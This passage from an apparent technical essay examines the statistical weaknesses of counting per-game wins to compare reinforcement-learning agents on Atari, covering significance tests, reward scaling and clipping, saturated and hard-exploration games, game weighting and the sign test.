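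In their benchmark, Machado and colleagues tested whether each agent's score changed between 100 and 200 million frames. Blob-PROST, with 24 runs, scored lower at 200 million on only 10% of the games, and the drop was significant on three. DQN, with 5 runs, had no significant drops, although its mean score on Breakout fell from 57.9 to 35.1. Counting significant drops therefore makes DQN look like the more stable agent, though the researchers judged it less stable. They warn that five runs may have been too few for the test to detect real differences.

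Testing each game separately also produces false wins. If two agents are identical, 57 tests at the 5% level will still produce about three significant differences on average, and the chance of at least one is 95%. With five runs per game, the identical agents would typically have one or two significant wins each, which is hard to distinguish from the result for the agent that is better everywhere, about four wins and perhaps one loss.

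Hundal and colleagues ran such tests on their three strong PPO implementations. The three performed about equally well overall, but a test of whether all three had the same mean found a significant difference on nine of the 56 games, where chance alone would give about three. Matching the episode limits removed three of the nine. A common correction, the Bonferroni adjustment, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Applied to their p-values, it would have left four of the original nine games, and only Chopper Command once the episode limits matched. On that game, the original implementation scored about 900 points and the other two more than 5,500. The adjustment protects well against false wins but makes small real ones even harder to find. With five runs per agent and 57 games, the gap between two agents on a game would have to exceed three standard deviations to count.

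A test on very few runs can also greatly overstate certainty when the runs happen to agree. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn under safety constraints, compares results from 3 and from 20 runs on eight tasks outside Atari. On two tasks the confidence interval was wider with 20 runs than with 3, because the first three results were close together and the next 17 differed from them.

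How many runs would be enough? The standard formula for comparing two means is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of runs per agent, $\Delta$ the true difference, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs, $\alpha$ the significance level and $1-\beta$ the chance of detecting the difference. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. Halving the difference quadruples the runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, calculates that its setting requires about 16 runs per method to detect a gain of 5 percentage points and 99 to detect a gain of 2. It also warns against using the fluctuation within a single run as $\sigma$.

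For the agent with a 60% chance on every game, detecting each lead at the 5% level with 80% probability takes about 120 runs per agent per game, or roughly 14,000 runs for two agents over 57 games. At the 2 to 3.5 GPU days per run that Nagarajan and colleagues reported, one comparison would take 75 to 135 GPU years. Agarwal and colleagues completed 100 runs per game, but on Atari 100k, where each run is far shorter.

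## Do different reward scales make a win count invalid?

A common objection to counting wins is that Atari games award points on very different scales. The highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) explain in *Return-based Scaling* that score differences reflect the size of each reward, how often rewards arrive and how long an episode lasts.

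A win, however, depends only on which of two scores is higher. For any positive constant $c$ and any constant $d$,

$$\bar{x}_A > \bar{x}_B \iff c\,\bar{x}_A + d > c\,\bar{x}_B + d$$

If Pong gave ten times as many points for everything, every Pong score would be ten times higher and the same agent would win. Each game's winner is decided separately, so such a change of units cannot alter a win count, even if each game has its own $c$ and $d$.

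Rescaling one game's scores can change which agent has the higher total, but not which agent won more games. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) compares Double DQN with a new version that uses a method called Pop-Art. The Pop-Art version won 31 games, lost 25 and tied one. The original still has the higher total, by more than 40,000 points, because it scored 253,655 more on Video Pinball. If Video Pinball gave a tenth as many points, the Pop-Art version would have the higher total by about 180,000, and the win count would still be 31 to 25.

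### Why normalising does not settle it

Human-normalised scores don't depend on a game's units either. Multiplying every score by ten, including the human and random ones, multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by ten. But normalising gives each game a weight, which can cause the same kind of trouble. The difference between two agents' mean normalised scores is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{\bar{x}_{A,g}-\bar{x}_{B,g}}{h_g-r_g}$$

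where $h_g$ is the human's score on game $g$ and $r_g$ is the score of random play. A point is worth more on games where the human barely beat random play. On Video Pinball the human led by only 1,411 points, so a deficit of 253,655 points becomes one of almost 18,000%. That single game lowers the Pop-Art version's mean difference over 57 games by 315 percentage points. With it, the mean difference is about −256%, and without it about +60%. (The paper reports +34%. The usual formula reproduces its median difference of +0.4% from the printed scores but not its mean, so van Hasselt and colleagues may have calculated the mean in some other way.)

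The clearest example is the earlier one from Zaxxon. When Bellemare and colleagues normalised scores by the range of their simple policies' scores, which was about 2 points on Zaxxon, that game alone put LSH on top. The last row below shows how many other agents each agent beat in the paper's paired tests.

| | Basic | BASS | DISCO | LSH | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on Zaxxon | 1,392 | 2,069 | 70 | 3,365 | 304 |
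| Normalised score on Zaxxon | 696 | 1,035 | 35 | 1,683 | 152 |
| Amount this adds to the average over 55 games | 12.7 | 18.8 | 0.6 | 30.6 | 2.8 |
| Agents beaten, of four | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

LSH beat only DISCO in the paired tests. It was the best of the five at Zaxxon, but its lead in the average depended on how badly the simple policies had done there. If one of them had scored 200 points, LSH's normalised score on Zaxxon would have been about 17, which would have added only 0.3 to its average, even though the agents' play would have been the same.

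Normalising by random play alone caused similar problems. On Freeway, random play scored close to 0, so agents that scored 10 to 20 points got normalised scores in the thousands. On Asteroids, random play scored higher than all five learning agents, so none of them reached a normalised score of 1.

Human references are usually less extreme, but a few games still have an outsized effect on the mean. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as games that would inflate it on Atari 100k. *The Reactor* (2017) argues that the human-normalised mean gives more weight to games that "computers are good and humans are bad at", so comparing agents by it is almost the same as comparing them on a small subset of the games. The paper therefore also ranks the agents on each game and counts head-to-head wins. Another remedy is to use an average that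 leaves out extreme scores, but this also relies on assumptions.

### A tenth of a point and 234,020 points

A count treats all wins as equal, but their margins can be very different. The Pop-Art version won Freeway by 33.4 to 33.3 and Atlantis by 340,076 to 106,056. The count of 31 wins to 25 also makes the two agents look similar, although changing how the agent handled rewards drastically raised some scores and lowered others. The score rose from 5,409 to 49,066 on Centipede, while on Star Gunner it fell from 60,142 to 589, which is less than random play gets.

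A win count loses this information because it does not depend on the units of the scores. Stretching and shifting can turn 33.3 and 33.4 into 106,056 and 340,076, so a summary that uses only two scores per game and is unaffected by stretches and shifts must treat the two games alike. Measuring the size of a win requires a third number, such as a human's score, the best known score or the standard deviation between runs. Using any of these raises the question of how to weight the games again.

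A simple alternative is to publish the raw scores next to the count, as *AtariBench* does with its ranks. Readers can then check whether a difference in rank reflects a large gap or a small one on a game with a narrow range of scores.

### The same improvement can win one game and not another

Games also differ in how much scores vary between runs, and this does affect the count. Suppose both agents' scores on a game follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and A's true mean is higher by $\delta$. Then A's per-game win probability is

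$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes $\delta$ and $\sigma$ equally, so $p$ stays the same. The ratio of $\delta$ to $\sigma$ can still differ greatly from game to game.

In the 24-run results quoted earlier from Machado and colleagues, the standard deviation was less than 1% of the mean score on Freeway and about 21% on Beam Rider. If a new version of the agent raised the mean score by 2% on both games and left the spread unchanged, a single run of it would beat a run of the old version about 99% of the time on Freeway but only 53% of the time on Beam Rider. The new version would need a mean score about 67% higher than the old one's to win as often on Beam Rider as it does on Freeway.

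Taking 2% of the score is only one way to define "the same improvement". If the improvement is instead 2% of the gap between random play and the human reference, the probabilities become 98% and 69%, so the difference is smaller, but the agent is still much more likely to win Freeway. A new agent that improves modestly on every game will therefore tend to win the games whose scores vary little between runs, and those wins don't mean that it improved more on them.

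Ties also depend on the game, since agents are most likely to tie where they score few points or none. Rescaling scores cannot break a 0–0 tie. Van Hasselt and colleagues write that the Pop-Art version did at least as well as the original on 32 of 57 games, a count that includes a 0–0 tie on Montezuma's Revenge. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) instead compares agents run by run, over 12 games with 10 runs each, and drops any pair with equal scores before counting.

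### When the agent with the higher mean usually loses

Comparing agents run by run can also give a different winner from comparing their means. Suppose agent A scores 1,000 on a game in every run, while agent B scores 100 in nine runs out of ten and 20,000 in the tenth. B's mean is (9 × 100 + 20,000) / 10 = 2,090, more than twice A's. But if we pick one run of each agent at random, A wins 90% of the time.

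A win count goes by the mean, so the result here depends on how many runs the researchers can afford.

| Runs per agent | Chance that B has the higher mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 24 | 71% |
| 100 | 98% |

With one run each, A would almost certainly get the win, and with 100 runs B would. A single run mostly shows which agent is more likely to do better in one attempt, while many runs show which has the higher expected score. On this game those are different agents, so the extra runs don't correct an error. A method that pairs up individual runs, as *Endpoint Replay* does, would give A about nine pairs out of ten however many runs there were.

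Which agent is better depends on what someone wants to do with it. A is the better choice for a person who can train only once, unless 1,000 points is too low to be useful. Someone who can train ten times and keep the best player would probably do better with B, since ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one 20,000-point player.

Taking logarithms reverses the order of the means. In base 10, A's score becomes 3 in every run. B's becomes 2 in nine runs and about 4.3 in the tenth, for a mean of 2.23. Every pairing still has the same winner, because a higher score always has a higher logarithm.

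The earlier claim about units has a limit. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which agent has the higher mean, but a transformation that squeezes high scores together can. When individual runs are compared instead, any transformation that keeps higher scores higher leaves the result the same. This difference matters because game points aren't an even measure of skill. If a game doubles its rewards at every level, an agent that gets a few levels further in one lucky run can have a much higher mean, even if it usually gets less far than its rival. The scores alone can't settle whether that agent deserves the win, because that is a judgment about what the points are worth.

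Real results can be skewed like this, though less neatly. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which an agent's mean return is about −425, although a typical run gets −450 and a few get −250. If those were the only two outcomes, one run in eight would get −250. A rival that always got −440 would have a lower mean but win seven out of eight pairings. In the Atari results described earlier, Blob-PROST's mean on Up 'n Down was above DQN's score, but its median run was well below DQN's score.

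The shape of the score distribution depends on the agent as well as the game. Clary and colleagues found two clusters of Q\*bert scores with only one of their three agents, so they concluded that the game was probably not the cause. Rescaling the game's scores can't remove the clusters, because it stretches or shifts every agent's scores in the same way.

### Agents that train on one reward and are judged on another

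Reward scale affects the comparison of finished scores, but it can also change what an agent learns during training. The usual way to prevent this is reward clipping. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used it in the first version of DQN, described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). During training, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. They then evaluated the agent on the real game score.

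They did this so they could use one learning rate, the setting that controls how far each error changes the network, for every game. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that this is difficult with raw rewards because, in ordinary training, the changes to a network's lower layers grow with the square of the size of the values it is trained to predict. If a game gives ten times as many points, those changes become a hundred times larger.

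They also measured the typical size of the gradient, which determines each change to the network, while Double DQN learned each of the 57 games.

| How the agent handled rewards | Range of typical gradient sizes over 95% of games |
|---|---|
| Raw rewards | more than six orders of magnitude |
| Clipped rewards | almost four |
| Raw rewards with Pop-Art | less than two |

With raw rewards, any single learning rate is far too small for some games or far too large for others. The problem was severe in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), which trained each agent to play all the Atari games. Without reward clipping, the comparison agents that lacked Pop-Art learned nothing on at least half of the games.

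Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. It learns to collect rewards as often as possible, whatever they are worth. This is harmless in Pong, where every reward is already 1 or −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25, but an agent trained on clipped rewards values them equally. *First return, then explore* (2020) names Pitfall! and Skiing as games where the relative size of rewards indicates which actions matter.

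Pop-Art keeps the real rewards but standardises the values that the network has to predict. It tracks their running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and trains the network on

$$\tilde{y} = \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

for each target value $y$. Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in game points stay exactly the same. Other researchers have found different solutions. *First return, then explore* multiplies all of a game's rewards by one constant, which keeps their relative sizes. Agent57 uses a function that compresses large values, an approach that *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes as the dominant one for unclipped rewards.

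Training on the true rewards can change which games an agent wins, but it doesn't guarantee a higher score. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art version of Double DQN, which trains on the true rewards, learned to hunt ghosts and beat the clipped version by 4,964 points to 2,711. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art version learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped version ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, yet it won by 8,339 to 4,870. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain that the clipped version's safer strategy earns more in the long run, and that both agents consider only about the next dozen seconds of play.

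When one agent clips its rewards and the other doesn't, some wins may come from this difference more than from the method being tested. The count is still a correct record of how many games each agent scored higher in. To use it as evidence for the method, researchers should treat both agents' rewards the same way, or at least report what happens when they do.

Reward scale can therefore affect a win count through training, but not through the counting itself. Multiplying Pong's scores by 1,000 after training would not change who wins, but multiplying its rewards by 1,000 before training could ruin an agent that learns from raw rewards. An agent that receives only their signs would learn exactly as before. When games have unequal scales, we can't be sure that every agent had a fair chance to learn every game with the same settings. Putting all the games on one scale would restore that assurance,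 but a win by a tenth of a point would still count as much as a large one, and an agent could still have the higher mean on a game and lose most of its pairings.

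## Do easy games decide the result?

A win count gives every game the same weight, so it mostly reflects the most common kind of game in the set. An agent can fail completely on the hardest games and still win the count. In the comparison with Agent57 described earlier, MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! but won by 33 games to 23.

A narrow win and a wide one add the same amount to a count of games won. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEME, a version of Agent57 that learns from far less experience, and compared its scores after 1 billion frames of training with Agent57's after 90 billion. On Boxing, where the maximum is 100, Agent57 averaged 99.93 and MEME 99.85. On Alien, Agent57 averaged about 253,000 and MEME about 84,000. Each game counts as one win for Agent57, which won 30 of the 57 games to MEME's 27.

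### Games near the maximum score

On at least six of those games, both agents are close to the highest score the game allows.

| Game | Agent57, 90 billion frames | MEME, 1 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 99.93 ± 0.03 | 99.85 ± 0.14 |
| Double Dunk | 23.64 ± 0.06 | 23.70 ± 0.44 |
| Freeway | 32.13 ± 0.71 | 33.97 ± 0.02 |
| Pong | 20.29 ± 0.65 | 19.31 ± 2.42 |
| Surround | 8.83 ± 0.58 | 9.82 ± 0.05 |
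| Tennis | 23.40 ± 0.15 | 22.79 ± 0.65 |

The gaps on Boxing and Double Dunk are smaller than MEME's reported spread, so retraining could easily change the winner. The gap on Freeway is probably real, but it amounts to about two more road crossings per game.

Agent57 and MEME each won three of the six saturated games, and without those games Agent57 would lead by 27 to 24. Saturated games therefore didn't decide this comparison, though they could have. If each of the six were a coin toss, MEME would win at least five about 11% of the time, which would give it the higher overall count. When one agent is much better on the remaining games, saturated games make it look less dominant than it is, because each adds about half a win to both agents' counts on average.

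Whether a game is saturated depends on how long the agents train. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compares six versions of the Rainbow agent that differ in how they explore. Their Boxing scores ranged from 45 to 76 after 10 million frames and from 91 to 98 after 50 million. Between those two points, NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights, moved from fifth place to first.

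Researchers can also still use a saturated game to compare agents if they measure something other than the final score. Kapturowski and colleagues recorded how many frames each agent needed to pass the human reference. MEME needed fewer on all 57 games, by a factor that ranged from 9 on Road Runner to 721 on Skiing.

### Games on which nobody scores

At the other extreme, neither agent has learned anything useful about a game. If both score zero, as on Montezuma's Revenge, the tie drops out of the count. Games that agents failed to learn used to make up a large part of the set. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) trained an agent called A3C on 60 games. On 15 of them, the agent failed to score even 50% better than random play. A version with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens still failed on 10.

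Two agents that both fail at a game don't always tie, because some games take points away. These are the Pitfall! scores of two of the Rainbow versions from Ali Taïga and colleagues. One explores by occasionally acting at random, and the other, called CTS, gets a bonus for unfamiliar screens.

| Pitfall! | After 10 million frames | After 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −13.3 | −4.0 |
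| CTS bonus | −2.4 | −13.9 |

CTS had the best score of the six versions at 10 million frames and the worst at 50 million. Neither agent ever averaged above zero, so the win went to the one that lost fewer points.

### Grouping games by exploration difficulty

Many agents explore with a rule called ε-greedy, which usually takes the action the agent rates highest and occasionally takes a random one. Bellemare and colleagues (2016) call a game easy to explore if this rule is enough to find a high-scoring way to play, and hard if it isn't. They divide the easy games by whether the agent plays roughly as a person would or collects points without pursuing the game's goal, and the hard games by whether rewards are frequent or rare. Ali Taïga and colleagues reprint the grouping, which covers 53 of the usual 57 games. Here is how the wins of Agent57 and MEME divide among the groups.

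| Group | Games | Agent57 wins | MEME wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, played as intended | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| Easy, points by exploit | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Hard, frequent rewards | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Hard, rare rewards | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Not classified | 4 | 3 | 1 |

About two thirds of the classified games are easy, so an agent could lose all 17 hard games and still win 36 to 17 by winning every easy one. Agent57 leads MEME 20 to 16 on the easy games, but MEME leads 10 to 7 on the hard ones. Agent57's overall lead of three games therefore depends on the easy games and the four unclassified ones. MEME is the better choice for tasks with rare rewards, since it won six of the seven games of that kind with a ninetieth of Agent57's training.

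The labels are old, however, and the "hard" games now vary widely in difficulty. Ali Taïga and colleagues point out that these games counted as hard because a DQN agent with ε-greedy exploration did badly on them, and that stronger agents now do better with the same exploration rule. Freeway is in the rare-reward group, yet after 50 million frames all six of their Rainbow versions scored between 33.3 and 33.7, close to the maximum. The ε-greedy version scored 1,460 on Venture, above the human reference of 1,187.5, but it still scored below zero on Pitfall!, where many agents make no progress.

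The same experiments show how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of games. Researchers often developed exploration bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, where CTS scored 2,550 points after 50 million frames, against 553 for ε-greedy. But CTS scored higher than ε-greedy on only 19 of the 60 games in the table, and on only two of the seven hard games with rare rewards, one of which was Montezuma's Revenge.

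Ali Taïga and colleagues trained the agents for 200 million frames and reached a similar conclusion. All the bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge, but on the other six rare-reward games they were no better than ε-greedy, which clearly won on Gravitar. On five games traditionally used for tuning, four of them easy, NoisyNets gave the most consistent improvement. The two small sets favored different methods, and Ali Taïga and colleagues concluded that only results on the whole set could show which was best. They also retuned two of the bonuses on a different group of mostly easy games, and their overall findings did not change.

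### Difficulty and discrimination

Exploration is only one reason a game can be hard. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, estimated difficulty from the results themselves, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. They collected scores for about 40 learning methods on 49 games and counted a success whenever a method matched or beat the human reference. They then fitted this curve to each game:

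$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_g(\theta - b_g)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a method's ability, $b_g$ is the game's difficulty and $a_g$ is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A game with discrimination near zero doesn't separate good methods from bad ones, however difficult it is.

The researchers had no variation to fit in eight of the 49 games, because every method scored below the human on seven of them, including Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, and every method scored above the human on Krull. Of the remaining 41 games, 37 had positive discrimination and four had negative discrimination, meaning that better methods were less likely to succeed on those four.

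Tennis was one of those four, with a discrimination of −0.13. It also had the highest difficulty value, 8.22, but when discrimination is negative, a high difficulty value doesn't mean that few methods succeed. The formula gives a method of ability 0 a 74% chance of success on Tennis and a method of ability 2 a 69% chance. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest that this happens because an agent can avoid a heavy defeat by never serving. A weak agent that does this can outscore one that tries to play.

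These results apply most directly to counts of games above a human score. In such a count, the eight games without a fitted curve add the same number to every method's total, so they can't affect which method leads. In a head-to-head count, these games still have winners, because one agent can outscore another when both are far below the human score.

The list of uninformative games also goes out of date. No method in the 2018 data reached the human score on Alien, but Agent57 and MEME both scored many times higher. Since both agents beat the human on all 57 games, a count of games above human level can't distinguish between them. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo stress that their estimates depend on which methods and games are in the data.

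### How few games predict the rest

Many of the 57 games also give overlapping evidence. To measure the overlap, Aitchison and colleagues gathered published results for 62 algorithms and tried to predict each algorithm's median normalised score over the full set from its scores on a few games. They took logarithms of the normalised scores so that games with huge scores would not dominate, and tested every set of five games.

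The best set, called Atari-5, was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. It predicted the median to within about 10%. A single well-chosen game can predict the median better than seven chosen for other reasons. Name This Game alone had a typical error of 27%, compared with 39% for the seven games in the first DQN paper.

Individual games differed widely in how well they predicted the median score across games. Zaxxon accounted for 90% of the variation in the log-scaled median and Surround for 0.2%, yet a win count gives them the same weight. Aitchison and colleagues attribute the poor predictions from Surround, Pong and Tennis to their low maximum scores, which most algorithms easily reach. Games that are hard to explore also predicted poorly, because many algorithms did no better on them than random play.

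Some games are nearly duplicates. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, which have very similar rules, had the most strongly correlated scores of any pair. Agent57 beat MEME on both, so its skill at one kind of maze game probably earned it two wins. At the other extreme, algorithms that did well on Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and River Raid tended to do worse on Skiing, with correlations of about −0.5. Skiing gives its whole reward at the end, and agents easily learn to race downhill and ignore the penalties for missed flags.

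The 62 algorithms range from simple linear methods to Agent57, and an algorithm that is much stronger overall will tend to score higher on almost every game. But two similar agents can differ from game to game, so the other 52 games may still be needed to compare them.

Aitchison and colleagues tested Atari-5 on results for four agents from a paper outside their data. Two of the agents, C51 and IQN, had medians of 109% and 129% on the full set of games, but Atari-5 estimated 96% and 95%. The estimates reversed the agents' order and differed by one percentage point instead of 20. Because Atari-5 is designed to predict the median, it reveals little about success on the hardest games, for which Aitchison and colleagues recommend separate tests.

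### What happens when the set changes

The choice of games also affects other summaries. The median normalised score of OPR, the agent in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, falls from 148.4% on 49 games to 127.5% on 56. The paper explains that on several of the seven extra games, no agent trained for so short a time is competitive.

Adding seven games to the original 49 can move the median down the list by only three or four places. The median of 49 scores is the 25th highest, and if all seven new scores were at the bottom, the new median would lie between the 28th and 29th highest of the original scores. But scores in the middle of the list can be far apart, so that small move was enough to lower the median by 21 points.

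This problem affects a win count less, because seven extra games can change each agent's total by at most seven. That can still decide a close result. On the 49 games, OPR beat an older method called self-imitation learning on 26, a lead of three. Against published scores for PPO, it won 36, so losing all seven extra games would still have left it well ahead.

### The case for equal weights

Replacing the win count with a mean or median still weights the games, only less visibly. *The Reactor* argues this in detail, objecting that means favour games at which machines are good and humans are bad. It lists ten games with high scores, including Breakout, Video Pinball and Star Gunner, that can account for more than half of the variance between algorithms.

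The median has the opposite fault, in that it mostly ignores very easy and very hard games. Only the scores near the middle affect its value. The agents in that paper typically had medians between 1 and 2.5 times the human reference. A score of 2,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge is below the human reference, so lowering it to zero would not change a median in that range.

The paper therefore also gave each agent's average rank across the games, along with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two agents swap scores on any game, however hard, their average ranks change. The same argument applies to win counts, because with two agents and no ties, an agent that wins $W$ of $G$ games has an average rank of $2 - W/G$. In practice, an agent that combined two improvements to DQN had a higher median than an agent with only one of them, 1.72 against 1.51, but a worse average rank, 5.44 against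 5.19.

This is a good reason not to rely on the median alone, but ranks don't completely solve the problem of hard games. If an agent improves from 0 to 2,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge while its rival scores 3,000, the agent's average rank and win count stay the same, because they change only if it overtakes another agent. Swapping the Boxing scores of 99.93 and 99.85 would change both measures as much as swapping the scores on Montezuma's Revenge.

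Giving every game equal weight helps show that an improvement is widespread, as with the 51 wins out of 57 discussed earlier. OPR's 36 wins against PPO, for example, consist of 25 of the 35 easy games, 8 of the 9 hard games with frequent rewards and 3 of the 5 with rare ones. But equal weighting is a problem when readers take the count as a measure of general ability, because nobody chose the games so that each skill would appear equally often. It is also misleading when a close result depends on saturated games or near-duplicates.

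### Leaving games out, weighting them or splitting the count

The simplest remedy is to leave out games on which both agents are near the maximum. Researchers should set the rule before they see who won, or they could keep the ones that favour their own agent. Leaving out every easy game would go too far, because it could hide serious failures. On Robotank, an easy game, five of the Rainbow versions scored between 59 and 64 after 50 million frames, while CTS scored 4.6.

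Another remedy is to weight the games:

$$W_w(A,B) = \frac{\sum_g w_g\,\mathbf{1}[\bar{x}_{A,g} > \bar{x}_{B,g}]}{\sum_g w_g}$$

With equal weights, an agent's score is its share of games won, and Agent57 leads MEME by 27 games to 26 on the 53 classified games. If the easy and hard groups each get half of the total weight, MEME leads with 51.6%. Hard games make up 32% of the classified set, and MEME leads once their weight passes about 39%. Nothing about the games justifies choosing a weight of 32% over 40%, so weighting can show at most that the two agents are close.

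Weights could also come from the data. Item response theory does something like this by accounting for each game's difficulty and discrimination when it estimates ability. In the 2018 analysis, however, ranking methods by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by average normalised score.

Reporting the count separately for each group avoids the need to choose weights. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* does this when comparing its method, OPR, with self-imitation learning. OPR won 26 of the 49 games, close to an even split, with 9 wins in the 14 hard games and 17 in the 35 easy ones. The median difference in normalised score was 2.5 percentage points in OPR's favour on the hard games and 13.2 against it on the easy ones. The easy games it lost were mostly tests of quick reactions, such as Pong and Breakout. This fits the paper's prediction that OPR would do best where rewards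 are sparse and skills build on one another.

The drawback is that each group is small. If two agents were equally good on 14 games, the number of wins would have a standard deviation of about 1.9, so nine wins would not be unusual, and the paper presents the split only as description. Groups also need to reflect which games are hard for current agents, and the 2016 labels are out of date for Freeway and Venture. One advantage of a small group over the full set is that a paper can print scores and spreads for all seven rare-reward games in its main text, so readers can see which wins are large.

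## Can a significance test rescue the count?

*AdaStop* (2023), which proposes a statistical test for comparing agents on a single task, gives the example of an agent that beats another on more than 20 of 26 games. It says such a comparison has no proper statistical guarantee, as far as its authors know. The sign test, an old and simple method, can provide one, but only under conditions that Atari comparisons may not meet.

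The sign test treats each game as a coin toss. If A and B were equally likely to win every game and no game could end in a tie, the chance that A would win at least $w$ of $G$ games would be

$$P(W \ge w) = \frac{1}{2^G}\sum_{k=w}^{G}\binom{G}{k}$$

A two-sided test doubles this number because an equally lopsided result in B's favour would have been just as surprising. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant.

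| Games | Wins needed | Two-sided p-value at that count |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 3.9% |
| 26 | 19 | 2.9% |
| 49 | 32 | 4.4% |
| 57 | 37 | 3.3% |

With 57 games, 36 wins would just miss the 5% threshold, with a p-value of 6.3%. The 40 wins in the opening example have a p-value of 0.3%, and 21 wins out of 26 have about the same. Some of the closer results from earlier sections have much higher p-values: 23% for MuZero's 33 to 23 lead over Agent57, 50% for the Pop-Art agent's 31 to 25, and 79% for Agent57's 30 to 27 over MEME.

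Ties need a rule. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends splitting them evenly between the two methods, and ignoring one if their number is odd, because ties are evidence that the methods are equal. The usual alternative is to drop them. In Demšar's own example, a tuned decision-tree program beats the untuned version on 10 data sets, loses on 2 and ties on 2. Dropping the ties leaves 10 wins out of 12, with a p-value of 3.9%. Splitting them gives 11 out of 14, with a p-value of 5.7%. (Demšar's table of critical values lists 11 out of 14 as significant at the two-sided 5% level, but the formula above shows that it just misses.)

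### What a significant result means

The null hypothesis of the sign test is that A wins half of the games, and a significant result is evidence that A wins more than half. Like the count, the test does not depend on the size of the wins, so if A won all 57 games by a tenth of a point each, the p-value would be practically zero.

It's also easy to misread which games the result is about. A p-value can be good evidence that A would still win more than half of these 57 games if both agents were trained again. But if the 57 games stand for a larger class, the same p-value can be nearly worthless as evidence that A would win more than half of the other games in it.

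### Unequal chances of winning

The test still works for either claim even if A's chance of winning a game differs from the one half that the formula uses for every game. For example, A may be almost certain to win Boxing and almost certain to lose Skiing.

The first case is new games, where someone draws each game at random from a large collection, trains both agents on it and records the winner. This is like drawing a coin from a bag of differently biased coins and tossing it once. Before the draw, every toss has the same chance of heads, the average over the bag. If the average chance of winning is one half, the number of wins follows the binomial formula exactly, however much the games differ.

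With a fixed list of games, the chances do differ from toss to toss. Let $p_g$ be the chance that A wins game $g$ when someone repeats the experiment with the same number of runs, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of these chances. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, write the variance of the count as

$$\mathrm{Var}(W) = G\,\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) - \sum_{g=1}^{G}(p_g-\bar{p})^2$$

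The first term is the binomial variance, and the second can only reduce it. A theorem of Hoeffding's says that among all such counts with the same mean, the binomial is the most spread out. *Another look at binomial and related distributions* (2023) gives the version of the theorem that covers both ends of the distribution at once. Extreme counts are therefore no more likely than the sign test assumes, so for fixed games the test raises false alarms less often than its stated 5%.

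The sign test can be extremely cautious. Suppose A has a 95% chance of winning on 28 games, a 5% chance on another 28 and an even chance on the last one. Its average chance is one half, but its win count has a standard deviation of 1.7 instead of the binomial 3.8. A would reach 37 wins less than once in 100,000 repetitions, although the binomial formula gives 1.7%. Because the test is so cautious, it can miss real leads. If A had a 95% chance on 33 games and a 5% chance on the other 24, it would win about 33 games in almost every repetition, yet the sign test would give 33 wins a p-value of 29%.

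For conclusions about only the games tested, the sign test mainly requires that luck on one game doesn't affect luck on another. Separate training runs satisfy this, even when two games are very similar. Extending the conclusions to new games also requires that the tested games be a random sample from some larger set.

### Where the games came from

Bellemare and colleagues drew the original test set of 50 games at random from 123 eligible ones, so a sign test on those games supports a claim about all 123. The test is a little conservative because the sample covers 41% of the population. If agent A would win half of the 123 games, its count in a random 50 has a standard deviation of 2.7, while the binomial formula gives 3.5.

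We can apply the test to the paired comparisons from that paper, leaving out undecided games. Only two of BASS's four leads are significant.

| BASS against | Wins and losses | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 48–5 | below 0.001% |
| LSH | 36–17 | 1.3% |
| Basic | 32–18 | 6.5% |
| RAM | 29–20 | 25% |

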